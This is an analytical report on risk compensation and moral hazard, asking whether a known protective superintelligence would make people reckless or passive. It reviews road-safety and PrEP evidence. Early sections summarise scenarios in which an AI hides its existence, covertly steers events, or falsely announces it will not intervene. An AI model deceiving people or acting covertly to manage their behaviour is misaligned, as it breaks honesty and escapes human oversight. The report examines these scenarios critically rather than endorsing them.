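# Risk compensation and moral hazard when people know a protector stands behind them

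## The claim that a known guardian makes people reckless or passive

People who know that something will protect or rescue them sometimes take more risks or make less effort to look after themselves. Psychologists and road-safety researchers usually call this risk compensation, and economists call it moral hazard. Standard examples are a driver with better brakes who follows the car in front more closely, a householder with theft insurance who gets careless about locking the back window, and a bank that lends to riskier borrowers because it expects a government rescue. How large these effects are, and whether they ever cancel out the protection's benefits, varies a great deal between settings.

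Some writing about advanced AI contains an extreme version of the same idea. If everybody knew that a very powerful and benevolent AI stood ready to keep humanity from serious harm, people might gamble with things they now handle carefully, or stop trying because the AI would take care of whatever they neglected. If so, an AI that cared about humanity would have a reason to hide. This report calls such an AI the guardian and the people in its care its wards. "Protector" is a broader term for any person, device, institution or believed-in being that lowers the chance of harm to someone else or reduces its effects, so a seat belt, an insurer and a parent all count.

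### Where the claim comes from

Some people hope for a guardian in real life as well as in fiction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, records five speakers who expect superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) to deal with threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

The best-known picture of a guardian that hides is the physicist Max Tegmark's "protector god", one of a range of futures with and without superintelligence in chapter 5 of *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). The AI in this scenario is nearly omniscient and omnipotent. It makes people happier only through interventions that preserve their feeling of controlling their own destiny, and it hides well enough that many of them doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke in the 1930s. It could also avert an accidental nuclear war in a way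 that people would attribute to luck, or give someone the idea for a useful invention during sleep. One drawback of hiding is that the AI lets some preventable suffering happen to avoid revealing itself.

Tegmark's reason for the hiding is that people need to feel in charge in order to feel that their lives have meaning and purpose, not that they would otherwise become careless. A neighbouring scenario, the "benevolent dictator", comes closer to the claim. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes it as one in which everybody knows that the AI runs society. People have whatever they want, but many find their lives pleasant and pointless, because the AI has already done the science and will supply any invention on request.

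The dictator scenario describes passivity under a known AI, but comparing it with the protector god scenario doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the AI. The dictator also bans weapons, limits births and provides nearly everything people desire, while the protector god leaves most decisions to people. If the dictator's subjects stop striving, the cause may be that they have nothing left to strive for, regardless of who they think provides for them.

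Tegmark remarks that, except for the hiding, the protector god resembles the "Nanny AI" of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, but the resemblance is looser than he suggests. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and blocking technologies that threatened its work. Goertzel chose the metaphor with care, since a nanny looks after children only until they grow up, and the Nanny AI would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

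Goertzel's nanny AI plan depends on people not becoming passive under its protection. The nanny is meant to give people 200 years to work out how to build far more powerful AI safely, and they would waste that time if they relaxed. Goertzel answers more than a dozen objections, but none of them is that people might stop trying. One suggestion, if the problem is still unsolved after 200 years, is to launch the nanny again for another couple of hundred. That is a sensible answer to the engineering question, but a rescue that can be renewed gives people no reason to hurry.

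*Free to Optimize*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, comes closest to stating the claim directly. Yudkowsky observes that some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong, though this does not happen to every overhelped child. He considers whether a superintelligence could avoid this effect by falsely announcing that it would not step in, and notes that the trick did not work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who each chaired the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but in Yudkowsky's view people want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe that they do.

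The same essay has a thought experiment about money that is worth going through, because it separates two troubles that are easy to run together. An AI wants a certain person to end up with at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that the person will earn $999,750, and hands over $250. That looks like almost no help at all. Yet if the AI would have made up any shortfall, however large, the person's work did nothing to secure the million. Now suppose that the AI hands over a flat $1,000,000 and leaves the person to earn the $999,750 on top. It has helped far more, and every dollar earned is still a dollar gained. So a ward's effort may really make no difference, or a ward may believe that it makes none and slacken. Hiding the guardian can cure the slackening. It does nothing for effort that is in fact futile. (Elsewhere, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that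 sets up better rules for the world and then fades into the background, which is a different remedy from lying.)

Similar claims appear outside this small literature. In theology, Swinburne argues in *The Problem of Evil* that God leaves room for human responsibility, since a father who puts his elder son in charge of the younger but promises to intervene at the first mistake has not really shared the work. Among writers on AI, *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people who let a far more intelligent machine choose their dinners, jobs, partners and votes because deciding is tiring. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, expects AI to make people less able and less willing to act as responsible agents. Chan replied in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher still had to show that people would largely give in to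 the temptation. The same objection applies to the others, who offer scenarios and analogies, some of them good, for what is an empirical question about how people behave under protection.

### Two predictions, not one

The claim covers two kinds of behaviour. People are reckless when they take risks they would avoid if they bore the full consequences. They are passive when they make less effort, learn less or take less responsibility because they expect a protector to act.

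Two hypothetical teenagers, Anna and Ben, have parents who promise to fetch them by car from anywhere, at any hour, with no questions. Anna goes to a party across town, long after the last bus, and drinks more than she would if she had to find her own way back. Ben stays near home, drinks nothing, and at seventeen still cannot read a bus timetable because a parent has always worked out the route. Anna takes more risk but actively arranges her own evenings, while Ben takes hardly any risk but is not learning to get around by himself.

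The prediction that a guardian makes people reckless can conflict with the prediction that it makes them passive. A climber on a rope attempts moves that would be too dangerous without one, and becomes a better climber by doing so. Evidence that protection makes people bolder therefore does not show that it makes them passive, and may be weak evidence that it does not.

### Risk compensation, moral hazard and hidden action

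Risk compensation is taking more risk because one feels safer. Moral hazard is taking less care, or using more help, because someone else bears part of the loss or expense. The two often occur together, but they have different causes.

Whether to expect recklessness or passivity depends on what the protector does. A traffic light prevents collisions, a seat belt limits injuries when cars collide, and an insurance policy pays for the damage. A guardian might prevent accidents, limit injuries, and make good the losses.

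A made-up example shows why this matters. Someone keeps a €600 bicycle at a railway station. Without a lock, the chance that thieves take it within the year is 20%. A lock costs €30 a year and halves the chance, whatever other protection there is. Now add, one at a time, a guard who drives off most thieves, a tracker that recovers the bicycle with €120 of damage, and an insurer who pays 80% of the loss. (Leave aside what the guard, the tracker and the insurance cost.)

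| Protection | Chance of theft without a lock | Owner's loss per theft | Yearly saving to the owner from a lock | Yearly saving to everyone from a lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | €600 | €60 | €60 |
| Guard (prevents) | 4% | €600 | €12 | €12 |
| Tracker (limits) | 20% | €120 | €12 | €12 |
| Insurance (makes good) | 20% | €120 | €12 | €60 |

With no protection, the lock is worth buying. With the guard, the tracker or insurance, it saves the owner €12 and costs €30, so a calculating owner goes without. An onlooker sees the same unlocked bicycle in all three cases. With the guard or the tracker, leaving it unlocked is sensible because the danger has shrunk and the owner bears all of what remains, so risk compensation need not be reckless. With insurance, the lock would still prevent €60 of loss for €30, but €48 of that benefit would go to the insurer. The owner drops a precaution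 that would be worth taking if the owner bore the whole loss, which is recklessness in the sense defined above.

A theft insurer could require owners to use a lock, but it usually cannot tell whether they do. Economists use the term "hidden action" for behaviour that affects the risk but that the protector cannot observe. Hidden action is the main reason moral hazard is hard to solve by contract, but it would be a small problem for an AI that monitored all human activity. Such a guardian could make its help conditional on reasonable care. It is less clear that a benevolent guardian would let a careless person come to harm.

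### Known against hidden

The claim is about how people act when they know they have a guardian, so the right comparison is with people who have an equally good guardian and do not know it. Most research instead compares people who have some protection with people who have none. The table uses the example of the bicycle and the guard to show how different these comparisons are. Each cell gives the owner's choice and the resulting chance of theft.

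| | Owner is aware of a guard, or thinks so | Owner is not aware of any guard |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard present** | Known protection: no lock, 4% | Hidden protection: lock, 2% |
| **No guard** | False security: no lock, 20% | No protection: lock, 10% |

A researcher who compared stations with and without a known guard would find that theft fell from 10% to 4%, and would correctly conclude that guards reduce theft. Someone defending the claim would compare the two cells of the top row and find, also correctly, that knowing about the guard doubled the rate of theft, from 2% to 4%. The guard alone lowers the rate by eight percentage points, and the owner's reaction raises it by two.

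People who know about a guardian can be less careful and still be better off, so reduced care alone doesn't show that the guardian should hide. In the example, the owner who knows about the guard loses €24 a year on average. The owner who does not know loses €12 and spends €30 on a lock, for a total of €42. The first owner suffers more thefts but still comes out ahead because taking care also costs money. This reasoning no longer applies when the harm falls on other people, as when a driver who feels safe hits a pedestrian.

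Studies that compare protection with no protection can still help test the claim. Someone who doesn't know about a guard has nothing to react to, and so should behave, at least at first, like someone without one. A study that measures behavior directly, such as whether owners use a lock, can therefore use unguarded people in place of people who are guarded without knowing it. This is harder for a study that only counts thefts, because the count reflects both the guard's work and the owner's reaction. Separating the two requires an independent estimate of what the guard would achieve if nobody changed their habits. Cases where people wrongly believe they are protected also help, because they isolate the effect of belief, though only in people without protection.

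Any finding, whether about seat belts or bank rescues, bears directly on the claim if the people compared had equal protection and differed only in whether they knew about it. If one group had no protection, the finding is relevant only for what it shows about how people behaved. In that case, a fall in total harm does not refute the claim, and a rise in carelessness does not prove that hiding the protection would be better.

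The difference between the effects of known and hidden protection can shrink over time. Owners at a station where bicycles are hardly ever stolen will eventually stop locking them, even if nobody has mentioned a guard. Tegmark's protector god would face the same problem on a larger scale. If every nuclear near-miss ended well, apparently through luck, governments might conclude that near-misses were not very dangerous. A hidden guardian could therefore cause some recklessness too.

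## How drivers spend added safety on more risk

Economists and road-safety researchers have argued about risk compensation in cars for more than fifty years. Most of their studies compare protected drivers with unprotected ones, so their most useful evidence on the claim about a guardian is about how people drive, such as how fast they go and how closely they follow other cars.

### Peltzman's model of the driver

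In the late 1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and energy-absorbing steering columns. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a model of how drivers would react.

Peltzman's driver wants both safety and what Peltzman called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. More intensity gets the driver there sooner but brings more crashes. A rational driver speeds up only as long as the time gained is worth more than the extra expected harm. A seat belt makes each crash less harmful, so driving faster adds less expected harm than before, and the driver will usually speed up.

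Suppose a driver who goes slowly has a 1% chance of a crash each year. A crash would cost her €10,000, so her expected loss is €100 a year. Each step up in speed adds half a percentage point to the chance of a crash, or €50 a year to her expected loss. The first step saves time that she values at only €30, so she stays slow. If a device then halves the harm that a crash does to her, the first step adds only €25 to her expected loss, and she takes it. She takes a second or third step only if the extra time it saves is also worth more than €25 to her.

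Engineers who assume that she will drive as before expect the device to save her €50 a year. The offset is the share of that €50 that her faster driving cancels.

| Driving after the device | Chance of a crash | Her expected loss | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1% | €50 | None |
| One step faster | 1.5% | €75 | 50% (partial) |
| Two steps faster | 2% | €100 | 100% (full) |
| Three steps faster | 2.5% | €125 | 150% (more than full) |

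Peltzman's theory allows any of these rows. (The traffic researcher Leonard Evans, writing on Science Serving Society, prefers the term "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation" because the responses in the literature extend beyond the range from no offset to a full one.) Even in the bottom row, the driver is better off by her own judgment, since she chose each step for the time it saved. But the device doesn't protect people outside the car, who face more danger as the number of crashes rises.

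A full offset is much more plausible for a weak safety device than for a strong one. If a device halves the harm per crash, drivers would have to crash twice as often to cancel its benefit, whereas 25% more crashes would be enough if it cut the harm by a fifth.

Drivers can also respond to less safety by taking less risk. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson describes doing this on a family drive. His seven-year-old daughter wanted to undo her seat belt to reach a book in the back. He and his wife agreed, but he slowed from between 65 and 70 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely than usual.

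### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman with a theory called risk homeostasis. Wilde held that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches a target level, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. A driver who feels safer than the target in a better-protected car therefore speeds up. In the table above, his theory always puts drivers in the 100% row. It implies that only measures that change the target itself, such as rewards for driving without a crash, would save lives for long.

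The stock example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. In *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) recounts that deaths and injuries fell sharply at once because drivers thought the roads had become dangerous and took great care. Accident rates returned to their previous level within about a year. This shows that drivers respond to the danger they perceive, but Peltzman would also expect that.

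Long-run death rates are harder for Wilde to explain. Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that the US rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, which compounds to a fall of more than 90%. If drivers had offset every improvement in cars and roads by taking more risk, the rate should have stayed roughly the same.

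Wilde could reply in two ways. People may have used the added safety to travel further, so that risk fell per mile but not per year. Or they may have come to want less risk. The second reply may be true, but the theory offers no way to measure how much risk people want, so it can explain any fall in deaths after the fact. A cleaner test needs a safety measure introduced suddenly in some places but not others, as seat-belt laws later were.

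### Peltzman's numbers and his critics

Peltzman tested the model on US accident data from 1947 to 1972. Using the years before regulation, he estimated how deaths varied with income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then projected deaths without the new rules and compared the projection with actual deaths. He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Fewer people died inside cars for a given amount of driving, but more pedestrians and cyclists died, and accidents that damaged only property increased.

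Peltzman's conclusion depends on his projection, which critics challenged. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that the death rates combined categories that should have been separated and that some of the proxy measures were unsuitable. When Robertson accounted for whether cars or motorcycles were involved and removed the distorting measures, results from the same model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Another critique, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to support any prediction.

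Economists who kept Peltzman's general approach but used more data mostly found a smaller offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the series to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved in cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model on a richer data set and found little or no offset.

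Peltzman has not strongly defended his original estimate. In an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the paper "a primitive piece of work" and said an undergraduate who handed it in today would have to redo it. He stands by the theory, and says his critics accept it too and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases. He also calls it "ridiculous" to read him as an opponent of seat belts. A driver who wears one may drive a little faster and still be much less likely to die.

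### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so researchers can use deaths in these groups to separate drivers' reactions to a belt law from the protection the belts provide. If more pedestrians and cyclists die after a law takes effect, and nothing else has changed, drivers have probably become less careful.

William Evans and John Graham applied this test in 1991 to all fifty US states over the years 1975 to 1987. By Vrolix's account, deaths among car occupants fell by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted, so they rejected risk homeostasis. They also found 3.4% more deaths among motorcyclists, 8.7% more among pedestrians and 14.3% more among cyclists in states with "secondary" laws, under which the police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. This is surprising if drivers were compensating for added safety, because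 secondary laws persuade fewer people to buckle up.

Even at face value, the offset is modest. The United States then had about 35,000 deaths a year among car occupants and 5,000 among other road users. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would have saved 2,800 lives a year, and a 10% rise among other road users would have added 500 deaths, so drivers' reactions would have cancelled less than a fifth of the gain.

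Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) improved on this by measuring how many people wore belts. It covered every state from 1983 to 1997, mostly using roadside counts. Earlier studies that had data on belt use were open to bias, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. Cohen and Einav avoided this bias by looking only at the changes in belt use that the laws caused. Secondary laws raised use by about 11 percentage points, and "primary" laws, which let the police stop a driver simply for being unbelted, raised it by about 22. Each extra point saved around 136 lives a year. Deaths among people outside cars did not change significantly. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of the earlier findings of compensation, but these were no longer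 statistically significant once they corrected for the bias.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and the reduction persisted four or more years later, when drivers had had plenty of time to return to any target level of risk. Most of their estimates for people outside cars were indistinguishable from zero, but a few were not. When they weighted states by population, upgrading a secondary law to a primary one was usually associated with more deaths among people outside cars.

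These studies don't rule out some compensation that harms only the people in the car. Tests suggest that a belt cuts the wearer's risk of dying in a crash by about 45%. If a primary law raises belt use from 30% (the average in states without a law) to 52%, occupant deaths should fall by about 11%, somewhat more than the 5 to 9% that Anderson and colleagues found. Faster driving could explain the difference. Cautious people's greater willingness to obey belt laws could also explain it, because a law that mostly gets people who seldom crash to buckle up will save fewer lives than the tests imply.

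Crash tests and police reports suggest that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while state-level studies find a reduction of roughly 10%. Much of the difference arises because the figures measure different things. The higher ones compare one person's risk with and without a belt, while the lower ones measure how deaths across a whole state respond when belt use changes. Maheshri and Winston, who compare the two sets of figures, instead attribute the difference to methods that ignore drivers' behaviour.

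Experiments that measure driving directly do find that some people drive less cautiously when they start wearing a belt, at least at first. Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts round a track, and those who began without a belt and then put one on sped up. On a Dutch motorway, Janssen found that people who did not normally wear belts drove faster when made to wear them, and in a follow-up the new wearers also tended to follow other cars more closely. But the effect is apparently not large enough for studies to reliably find more deaths among other people.

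### Antilock brakes and airbags

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can brake hard and still steer. They should prevent crashes rather than make them less severe, and the evidence of risk compensation is stronger with these brakes than with seat belts.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had antilock brakes and the rest were otherwise identical. The antilock taxis crashed slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately, braked violently more often and got into more situations where someone had to swerve or stop to avoid a collision. In another year of company records, the two groups had the same number of accidents, but the antilock taxis had more of them on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.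 Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport and found that those with antilock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others.

An experiment by Grant and Smiley with 81 Canadian drivers comes closer to testing the claim about a guardian, because the drivers differed in what they knew about their protection and not only in whether they had it. Those who had been shown how much control the brakes gave them accelerated harder and took a curve faster than those who had not. The demonstration also gave them some practice, so knowledge may not account for the whole effect.

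Crash records are harder to interpret. Farmer and colleagues studied General Motors cars that gained antilock brakes with no other design changes. Fewer people outside those cars died, perhaps because drivers could steer around them, but the risk of a crash that killed someone inside rose by 24%. If drivers were taking more risks, they were mainly endangering themselves and their passengers, the reverse of what Peltzman reported.

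Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Unlike simpler comparisons, this approach could account for careful drivers who buy safe cars but would have had fewer crashes anyway. Neither airbags nor antilock brakes significantly affected collisions or injuries, and the economists concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

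The data are too thin for that conclusion. Only 16 of the accidents caused an evident injury or worse. The best estimate for airbags was a 20% fall in such injuries with a standard error of 25%, which is compatible with no offset, a full offset or anything between. The study also did not measure speed, so Winston and colleagues inferred the quicker trips from the lack of a safety gain.

### Warnings and driver assistance

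Many newer cars warn the driver of danger or do part of the driving. Adaptive cruise control, for instance, slows the car automatically to keep a set gap behind the vehicle ahead. Early experiments disagreed about how drivers use it. Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis found in a simulator that people drove faster with it and let the gap shrink further, and Ward and colleagues saw higher speeds and shorter gaps on a real highway. Stanton and colleagues found no difference in either. (Several of these experiments also found drivers slow to take over when the system could not cope, which is inattention rather than boldness and belongs with the later section on reliance on machines.)

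In the largest recent study of speed, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023), Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues matched all of Israel's speeding tickets for 2018 to 6,318 car models, covering 2.6 million cars. They looked at systems that warn drivers about drifting out of lane, getting too close to the car in front and nearby pedestrians. Models with any one of these systems had about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars, the distance driven and the type of car.

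Vertlib and colleagues used parking tickets as a rough sign of disregard for rules and found that the link between warning systems and speeding held only for car models whose drivers collected tickets. Perhaps warning systems embolden only people who already break rules. But the study compares car models, not individual drivers, so it cannot show that anybody sped up after getting a warning system. People who like to drive fast may prefer models that have one.

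Other recent work is more reassuring. Yu and colleagues (2021) recorded ordinary driving with a collision-warning system and found no change in how often people braked hard. Yue and colleagues (2019) estimated by simulation that driver assistance might achieve only about half its ideal effect but would still prevent 13 to 30% of crashes. Maheshri and Winston also cite their own 2025 research as credible evidence that even low levels of automation reduce accidents and deaths. That research relied on manufacturers having introduced assistance at different times in otherwise identical versions of the same car.

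### When drivers compensate

In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation likely. Drivers must notice the safety measure. It must affect them, for example by making driving easier or making them feel safer. They must also have a reason to change their behaviour and be free to change it. Drivers have that freedom on most roads because police enforce few traffic laws strictly.

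These conditions fit much of the evidence. Drivers notice improved brakes whenever they brake hard, whereas an airbag does nothing on an ordinary trip. Lund and O'Neill argued in 1986 that this direct feedback is why people compensate more for measures that prevent crashes than for measures that soften them. Motivation also matters. Racing drivers have more to gain than most commuters from turning safety into speed, and *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

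Hedlund's condition that people must notice a safety measure before they compensate for it supports the argument for a hidden guardian. But drivers can notice good brakes without being told about them. They learn from how the car behaves, much as bicycle owners learn from experience that thefts are rare at a station.

People can know about a protection and hardly notice it, so the condition also counts against the claim. A driver who read about the airbag in the manual may not think of it again for years. A guardian that stepped in only to prevent rare catastrophes would give people as little daily feedback as an airbag does, and the road evidence suggests that announcing it might change ordinary behaviour little. The comparison is weaker for a government or laboratory considering a dangerous project, since it has months to think about who would step in if things went wrong.

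## Medical trials and other tests of what people do once they feel protected

Medical researchers routinely compare a real treatment with a convincing fake, which road-safety researchers can't do with airbags. In a blinded trial, some participants get a drug and others get a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. Participants don't know which they have, so the trial measures what the drug does to the body. In an open-label trial, participants know what they are taking, so the results also reflect whatever they do differently because they know they have the drug.

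The most useful drug evidence comes from pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, which HIV-negative people take to avoid catching the virus. When it was new, many doctors worried that users would give up condoms. PrEP doesn't prevent gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis, so a rise in these infections that extra testing can't explain is a sign of risk compensation, much as extra pedestrian deaths are in seat belt research.

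### Blinded and open-label trials of PrEP

The iPrEx trial gave PrEP or a placebo to 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) points out that comparing the two groups cannot reveal risk compensation, because both had the same reasons to feel safe or unsafe. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) instead compared participants by which pill they thought they were taking. After 12 weeks, 553 believed they had the drug, 223 believed they had the placebo, and 1,429 said they didn't know. The guesses were unrelated to the actual pills, so the 553 and the 223 had about the same real protection but differed in which pill they believed they had. This is very nearly the comparison needed to test whether believing in a protector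 makes people take more risks.

Believing they had the drug did not visibly change participants' behavior. Among those who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom at the start, participants who thought they had the drug were about as likely to report it later as those who thought they had the placebo (a ratio of 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4). They were also no more likely to give it up once the pills stopped. In the placebo group, people who wrongly believed they had the drug felt protected when they were not. They caught HIV no more often than those who correctly believed they had the placebo, though the confidence interval ran from less than half the rate to nearly double.

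Participants who believed they had the drug reported more partners than the others, but they had also done so before anybody took a pill, with an average of 12.8 receptive partners in three months against 7.7. Without that earlier comparison, the difference could have been mistaken for risk compensation. Marcus and colleagues suggest that some people with riskier sex lives may have persuaded themselves that they had the drug because the belief eased their worries.

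iPrEx is a weak test because participants had little confidence that they were protected. They were guessing whether they were receiving PrEP, and even those who guessed confidently did not know how well it worked, because nobody did until the results came out. Only about a quarter of participants rated it as highly effective. A guardian that had announced itself and shown what it could do would inspire much more confidence.

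PROUD, an open-label trial at 13 English clinics, removed the guesswork. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, randomly assigned 544 men who had recently had anal sex without a condom to start PrEP at once or after a year. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group, a fall of 86% in the rate. PrEP had cut infections by only 44% in iPrEx, so knowing about the protection plainly did not ruin it. (The gap between the two figures doesn't show that knowledge made people more careful about sex. People who know that a pill is real have a better reason to swallow it every day.)

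There were still some signs of compensation. After a year, 21% of the immediate group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous 90 days, compared with 12% of the deferred group. The total number of partners did not differ significantly between the groups. More men in the immediate group were diagnosed with a bacterial infection (57% compared with 50%), but clinics had also tested them more often, and the difference almost disappeared once McCormack and colleagues adjusted for the extra testing. After the same adjustment, the groups had practically identical rates of rectal gonorrhoea and chlamydia, the infections most closely tied to receptive sex without a condom.

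PROUD compared men who knew they had protection with men who had none, so its evidence on risk compensation comes from how the men behaved. It suggests that a minority took more risks, but this barely reduced the drug's benefit. The drug cuts infections by 86%, so men would have to expose themselves to HIV about seven times as much as before to cancel its effect, and nothing in the trial comes close to that.

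The Partners PrEP study followed the same people from blinded to open-label treatment. Participants had a regular partner with HIV. According to *Effectiveness and safety of oral HIV preexposure prophylaxis for all populations*, a review of PrEP research, sex without a condom tended to become less frequent with that partner and more frequent with other people. Risk compensation could explain the increase with other people, but so could other changes in the couples' lives over that time.

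### Sex workers in Dakar

The men in PROUD had little reason to give up condoms other than preference. Sex workers can charge more for sex without a condom, so PrEP gives them a financial reason to take more risk. In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do so in Dakar, Senegal, where sex work is legal for women who register.

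The trial drew on 500 women from an earlier survey. A computer assigned 300 of them to an immediate referral for PrEP and 200 to a later one. Between September 2021 and January 2022, midwives and fellow sex workers telephoned the first group, explained PrEP and offered an appointment. Three to eight months after the referrals, interviewers who did not know which group a woman was in asked both groups about their last three clients. By that time, 46% of the first group were taking PrEP, as were 11% of the second group, even though they were supposed to be waiting for their referral.

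| Outcome | Effect of the referral | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking PrEP | +34.5 percentage points | 25.4 to 43.6 |
| Used a condom with the last client | +3.3 points | −4.0 to 10.6 |
| Used a condom with all of the last three clients | +11.0 points | 0.8 to 21.2 |
| Clients in a typical week | No change | −1.5 to 1.5 |

Women referred for PrEP were more likely to report using condoms with all three clients, whereas risk compensation should have made the second and third rows negative. The referral changed PrEP use for only about a third of the women, so the implied effect of PrEP itself is larger, at 25.8 points (interval 5.2 to 46.4).

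There are good reasons to doubt that increase. The analysis covers only 308 of the 500 women, because 95 could not be traced or refused the interview and 97 had left sex work. The results also rely on what women told an interviewer, and those who had just heard a health worker recommend condoms may have been more inclined to say they used them. Toh and colleagues tried to check this with a list method, in which a woman says how many statements on a list are true without saying which. Some lists include a statement about condoms and others don't, and the difference in the average count gives the share of women who use them. In the control group, this method's estimate of condom use was about 15 percentage points lower than the direct question's. The estimated effect of PrEP was still positive, but too imprecise to mean much.

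*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* includes a physical measure that the Dakar study lacked. It reports no increase in traces of semen among women taking PrEP, and suggests this may be because many of them did not feel protected. At some visits, fewer than half said they had taken all their pills in the previous week.

The women in Dakar had doubts about the drug as well. Asked to imagine sex with someone who had HIV, only 38% of PrEP users thought infection would be very unlikely with PrEP alone, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. With PrEP and a condom together, 91% thought it very unlikely. A woman with those beliefs would be accepting a serious risk for the extra money if she dropped the condom. The Dakar study therefore shows that a reward for risk isn't enough to produce compensation when people only partly trust their protection. It provides much less evidence about what the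 same women would do if they were sure of it.

### Before and after starting PrEP

Outside trials, people choose when to start PrEP, so before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues followed 1,326 users in the Copenhagen region for *Questioning risk compensation* (2024). Diagnoses of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose from 35 per 100 person-years before PrEP to 81 on it. Much of the rise came from extra testing, since users have a check-up every few months. After adjustment for testing and age, the increase was 35%.

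Weekly records showed that infections began to rise 10 to 20 weeks before the first pill. Von Schreeb and colleagues conclude that people seek PrEP when their sex lives are already becoming riskier, for instance after a monogamous relationship ends. That is plausible, but the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. A recent infection is one of the things that qualifies a person for PrEP in Denmark, so some clustering of infections just before the start is to be expected. When the researchers left out the six months before PrEP, the adjusted increase was 91% instead of 35%. They think the true increase lies between the two figures, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the increase PrEP caused.

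If people need time to learn that a protection works, compensation should grow over the years. Toh and colleagues note that it seems more evident in newer studies, where the men have more reason to trust the drug. But studies that followed groups for longer have had mixed results. In Belgium, *Daily and event‐driven pre‐exposure prophylaxis for men who have sex with men* reports that the share of receptive sex with casual partners without a condom rose during follow-up. In Amsterdam, *Sexual behaviour and incidence of sexually transmitted infections* reports that the number of such acts fell by about 8% with each additional year on PrEP.

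Many of these studies also recruited people who already took few precautions, so they had little room to become less careful. PROUD admitted only men who already had sex without condoms. *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* describes a group of African women, 89% of whom had not used a condom the last time they had sex before the study began. Dunn and Glidden point to men who have always used condoms and might stop because PrEP is available as the group that matters most here. Trials have not enrolled these men, so the research may be missing risk compensation where it would be largest.

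### Masks and vaccines

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people worried that masks would make wearers careless about keeping their distance. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent answer. The results on distance depended heavily on the method. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people stood or said they would stand closer to someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments, they kept the same distance or a greater one.

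The field results deserve more weight, since people choosing a distance from a figure on a screen can't catch a disease from it. One laboratory experiment also changes how to interpret the others. It measured how far apart people stood when masks were not an issue, and found that they kept the same distance from a masked person but stood farther from an unmasked one. The difference therefore came from added caution around unmasked people rather than boldness around masked ones.

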